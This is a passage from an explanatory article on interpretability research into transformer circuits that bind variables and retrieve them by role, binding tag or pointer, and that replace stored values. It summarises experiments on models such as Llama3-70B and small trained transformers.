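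Agreement in every case would show that the circuit has separate parts for the name and the value, but not that it can reassign a variable, because the two-line program has no rule for choosing among several matches. To test reassignment, researchers would have to compare the network with a program that always returns the latest value, using texts in which A has had more than one value.

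## Do transformers have circuits that look up by role or by pointer?

An induction head searches with the current token, so it can find only what came after that same token earlier. Some tasks need a different cue. The infants in Marcus's experiment heard "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and anyone who has learned the pattern will continue "wo fe" with "wo". The cue here has to be a role, "the first item of the group", because nothing has ever followed "fe". Since 2023, researchers have found circuits in trained transformers that search with a role, a tag or a pointer, and some of these circuits can replace an old value with a new one.

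### Roles in a pattern

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave problems of this kind to the open model Llama3-70B. Each prompt contained two complete groups of three tokens and a third group missing its last token. All three groups followed the same rule, ABA or ABB, and used random English tokens that never appeared in more than one group. The model supplied the correct final token 95 per cent of the time.

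Take the ABA prompt "cat sat cat", "dog ran dog", "pen mat". Yang and colleagues propose that three sets of attention heads produce "pen":

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the end of each complete group. At the second "cat", such a head finds the matching token earlier in the group and copies that token's place in the group, not the token itself. The result, "same as the first item", serves as the variable A.
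2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the ends of the complete groups and pick up the variable that should come next, A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, match A with the item that has this role in the unfinished group, and copy its token.

To test whether the first two sets carry variables or tokens, the researchers inserted activity from one prompt into another. Shortened to one complete group, the prompts looked like this:

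| Prompt | Rule | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| "cat sat cat", "pen mat" | ABA | "pen" |
| "sat cat cat", "mat pen" | ABB | "pen" |
| First prompt, with the variable from the second | ABB | "mat" |

In both prompts, the complete groups end in "cat" and the correct answer is "pen". The insertion should therefore make no difference if the heads carry tokens. If they carry variables, it should make the model follow the ABB rule on the first prompt and answer "mat", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Inserting the output of the early or middle heads shifted the model towards "mat". Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers did so only when almost every head was gone.

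Symbolic induction heads seem to be different heads from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, scores for the two functions had a correlation of only 0.13. A few heads could still do both, but the low correlation means that the standard test for induction heads would miss most of the symbolic ones. Symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly (0.82) with scores for a known type of head that summarises which task a set of examples demonstrates.

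The circuit can also handle a variable whose value changes between groups, which simple induction can't. A stands for "cat" in the first group, "dog" in the second and "pen" in the third, and the retrieval heads attend to the current group, so the earlier values no longer determine the answer. The variables aren't perfectly abstract, however, since the outputs of the first two sets of heads were still somewhat similar for the same token, even when its role had changed. The insertion experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the task needed only two variables.

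*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), by Paul Smolensky and colleagues, shows by explicit construction how a transformer can carry out symbolic operations. In one example, the prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then gives "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The correct continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Simple induction would get the first word wrong, copying "translated" because it followed the previous answer marker. The solution is a template that turns "x was V by y" into "V (y, x)", where x and y can each hold a whole phrase.

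The construction proves that a transformer can match by role and move multi-token phrases. The paper leaves open whether training produces this mechanism. The heads in Llama3-70B are partial evidence that it does, since they also convert tokens into roles and back, but only for single tokens.

### Tags shared by a name and its value

Many texts link a name to a value with other words in between. If a text says that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, a record of the previous token would link "Thailand" to "of". Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model instead adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to a name and its country:

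at "Alice": Alice + name tag 1; at "France": France + country tag 1

at "Bob": Bob + name tag 2; at "Thailand": Thailand + country tag 2

To answer a question about Bob's city, the model finds the country whose tag goes with Bob's and names its capital.

If the tags are simply added, researchers should be able to swap them by arithmetic. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between tags 1 and 2 by averaging over 500 samples. They added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original text.

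| Change | Questions about the first name | Questions about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Country tags exchanged | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Name tags exchanged | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both exchanged | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers because each name again matched its own country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Two further experiments intervened directly on the model to separate the tag from the country and from the country's place in the text. When the researchers replaced the activity at the first country with activity from the first country of another text, the model linked Alice to the new country, so the tag is independent of the country it is attached to. When they altered the position codes so that the two countries swapped places, the answers hardly changed.

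The tags also transferred between tasks. In a version with three people, where guessing gives 0.33, accuracy was 0.88 with tags estimated from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit and 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes. It fell to 0.47 with tags from short biographies, whose attributes were several tokens long.

Simple induction records every neighbouring pair of tokens, but binding tags link the items that the sentence links. In one task, the text even listed all the names before any of the countries. The researchers swapped the tags themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can rebind a name on its own. The model also confused tags that were too close to each other, which limits how many can work together. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also found one question-answering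 task on which a model used a different method.

Later studies found that such tags often encode order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes content-independent representations of order as a common finding. When the text lists the fruit in boxes A, B and C, and a question asks about box B, the model retrieves the position "second" and uses it to retrieve the second fruit. This fits the experiment with position codes if the model computes the order as it processes the list, because changing the codes afterward would not affect that order.

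### A pointer stored for later

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens to the order tags when a model answers a question. The model reads stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers what one character believes a container holds.

In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies a reference, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that the model may use later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place where the model will use that information. An attention head then matches the pointer with the address and fetches the information stored beside the address.

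The model uses two lookbacks in a row. The first matches the order tags of the character and the container, and returns the order tag of the drink. The second uses that tag to find the drink itself. The standard induction circuit lacks this indirection.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on Llama-3-70B that used two stories. In the first, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question asks about Carla's drink. In the second, Carla comes first and pours tea. The researchers took the model's activity at the last token of the second story and inserted it at the same point in the first. The model then gave an answer that was right for neither story.

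| Layers at which they inserted it | Answer | What the activity contained |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | "beer" | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | "tea" | The drink itself |

The first story's answer is "coffee" and the second's is "tea". "Beer" makes sense only if the model had stored "the first drink" and looked that up in the story it was now reading.

Prakash and colleagues call this fundamentally different from induction, which copies a token's identity to the following position but makes no second copy. Induction doesn't need one because the token itself serves as the cue when it appears again. Both circuits search by matching, but a lookback can search with something the model computed in an earlier layer. It can therefore chain lookups within a single prediction, whereas simple induction must output a token before using it as the next cue.

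The researchers found the same pattern in models with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. But each story had only two characters and two drinks, so the pointer only had to distinguish first from second.

### What happens with twenty pairs

Order tags become unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups. It distinguished three cues a model might use: the group's order, the name in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer.

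Suppose one text says Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second says Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the model's activity at the end of the second text, just before it retrieved the answer, and inserted it into the model's processing of the first text, where each cue leads to a different answer.

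| Cue in the inserted activity | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Order: "the second group" | "jam" |
| Name: "Ann" | "ale" |
| Pointer to "pie" | "pie" |

With 20 groups, order determined Gemma-2-2b's answers at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20 per cent of them in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model had stored "around tenth" instead of "tenth". The name and the pointer were much sharper signals and helped the model choose the right group.

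Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three cues in a formula that predicts the model's probabilities. Its predictions scored about 0.95, where 1 means identical to the model's. A formula that used only an exact order scored 0.44, but this comparison exaggerates the contribution of the other two cues, because the exact-order formula puts all its probability on one group and scores worse than an even spread would. A formula that used only a blurred order scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

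The model needs the pointer when the answer comes before the cue. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't have recorded "tea" at Tim's position, because information moves only forward through the text. It has to find a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers took activity from a second text whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the first. When they inserted this activity before retrieval, the model didn't say "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to in the first text. When they inserted it one layer later, the model did say "cod".

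This pointer identifies an item rather than a place, so it isn't an address in the programmer's sense. It finds "pie" in both texts, even though "pie" is in the second group of one and the third group of the other. It also fails the requirement that the cue be independent of the value, because if "cod" replaced "pie", the pointer would match nothing and an earlier step would have to supply a new one. The order tags behave more like addresses, since "second" leads to whatever is second.

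Retrieval also became harder when up to 500 tokens of filler separated the groups. Matching by name weakened, and the order signal became more blurred. The researchers suggest this may be why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

A head's queries and keys can contain cues for matching by order and by name. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found the two in separate subspaces. Training affects which cue a model relies on. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text matched by order for lists of up to eight objects, while models also trained on images mostly matched by content, even when the question was in text.

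### Following a chain of assignments

In ordinary sentences, a model has to work out which words name a variable. Wu et al. removed this difficulty by training a transformer on short programs. Each program had 16 assignments and a final question, and the answer could be up to four steps away. For example, if a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, then z is 8. Other assignments were distractors. Simple induction would not help, because the token after z is always "=".

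The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it learned in three phases. At first it had learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it favoured numbers from the first two lines, where long chains often start. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy passed 99.9 per cent. Runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

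Wu et al. traced the circuit by changing the number at the start of a chain and inserting the resulting activity at one place at a time. The number moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next in successive layers. One attention head handled both the second and third steps, which suggests the model uses a similar format at each step.

The circuit matches the variable's name, so its cue is still a token. But it stores the name on the left of "=" together with the value on the right, in different subspaces of the residual stream. Swapping only the number subspace between programs had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name subspace did so 87 per cent of the time. Wu et al. therefore describe the residual stream as addressable memory. The circuit also worked for combinations of variables and numbers left out of training,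 and it used the result of one lookup in the next.

If the answer was on the first line, however, the model still tended to use its old shortcut of taking it directly from there, and its accuracy dropped sharply on programs much shorter or longer than those in training. For answers further down, it remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps. A 13-step chain may be easier to follow than it sounds, because a program with 16 assignments then has room for only three distractors. Each variable in the paper's sample program receives only one value, so following such a program doesn't require handling reassignment.

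### Tokens with no fixed meaning

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on algebra problems in which every token's meaning changed from one text to the next. The problems came from finite groups, which are finite sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the hours on a clock under addition. On a three-hour clock, p might stand for 1, e for 2 and f for 0. The model would see facts such as "pp = e" (1 + 1 = 2), but never the numbers themselves.

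A single head did most of the copying. When the same fact had appeared earlier, the head attended to its answer. Inserting the head's output into another text raised the probability of the right token by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. If only the reversed fact was available, the head used that instead, with an effect of 0.48. Like an induction head, it matches tokens, but it matches two of them together.

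The model also had methods for facts it had never seen. Suppose the text contains "pp = e", "ee = p" and "fp = p", and asks for "pe =". In a group, two different facts with the same first element must have different answers, so "pp = e" rules out e. The same is true of facts with the same second element, so "ee = p" rules out p, which leaves f. Todd and colleagues found one subspace that promoted the members of the group and another that demoted the excluded ones.

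This goes beyond simple induction because the model combines several facts from the text and can reach an answer that it couldn't copy. It was nearly perfect on eight-element groups that weren't in its training data, but it was right only about 60 per cent of the time when the answer required chaining facts. When the researchers added a false fact that contradicted an earlier one, the copying head promoted both answers. This head has the same difficulty as simple induction when a name has had two values, although nothing in these texts indicated that one fact should replace the other.

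### Replacing a stored value

Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) tested reassignment directly in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, with a task that neuroscientists use to study human working memory. Each entry contains a register name, a symbol and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The model has to determine whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register.

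| Entry | Register 0 then holds | Register 1 then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Store 2 in register 0 | 2 | nothing |
| Store 5 in register 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ignore 4 for register 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Store 2 in register 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the next entry gives 5 for register 1, the right judgment is "different", because 2 has replaced 5. Register 0 is unaffected, although it holds the same symbol.

The researchers trained a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer. In the second layer, the key at each symbol encoded the register and whether the instruction was to store or ignore the symbol. The query specified a register. Entries marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention and ignored ones 0.4 per cent. When the researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in one key, attention moved away from that entry every time. When they changed the register in the latest matching key, attention went back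 to the symbol previously stored in the register the query specified.

This circuit searches by role and returns the latest value, so it meets the requirement that simple induction handles worst. The old value stays in the text, but the model stops attending to it. The brain model by Kriete and colleagues also used gates to separate roles from fillers, but this transformer learned its gates, while the brain model's designers built them in.

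The model learned both kinds of gating only when the task required it. In a control version, each register had its own set of symbols, so the symbol identified the register, and the model developed neither kind of gating. On pairs of registers and symbols that were missing from training, models that had learned gating on the full task were right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 89 per cent for models trained on separate symbol sets.

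Even on the full task, only 5 of 20 training runs reached perfect accuracy. With three registers instead of two, accuracy fell to 95.4 per cent, although the model could still access the whole text and had enough storage. Training first on two registers helped. Soni and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in learning to manage the registers, not in storing the symbols. The task also has explicit labels for the register and the instruction, which ordinary language seldom has.

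*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that large language models tend not to update a full description of the situation after each event. When asked what is in a box, they gather the relevant events and work out the answer then. The small model trained on programs seems to do something similar, since a simple classifier could recover all the variable values from its activity only 9 per cent of the time.

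*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) isolated circuits that handle a swap between boxes and preserve much of the full model's performance. The boxes in the texts were named with letters, and each object was a single token. Each text contained only one swap, so we don't yet know whether the same circuits can handle a longer series of changes.
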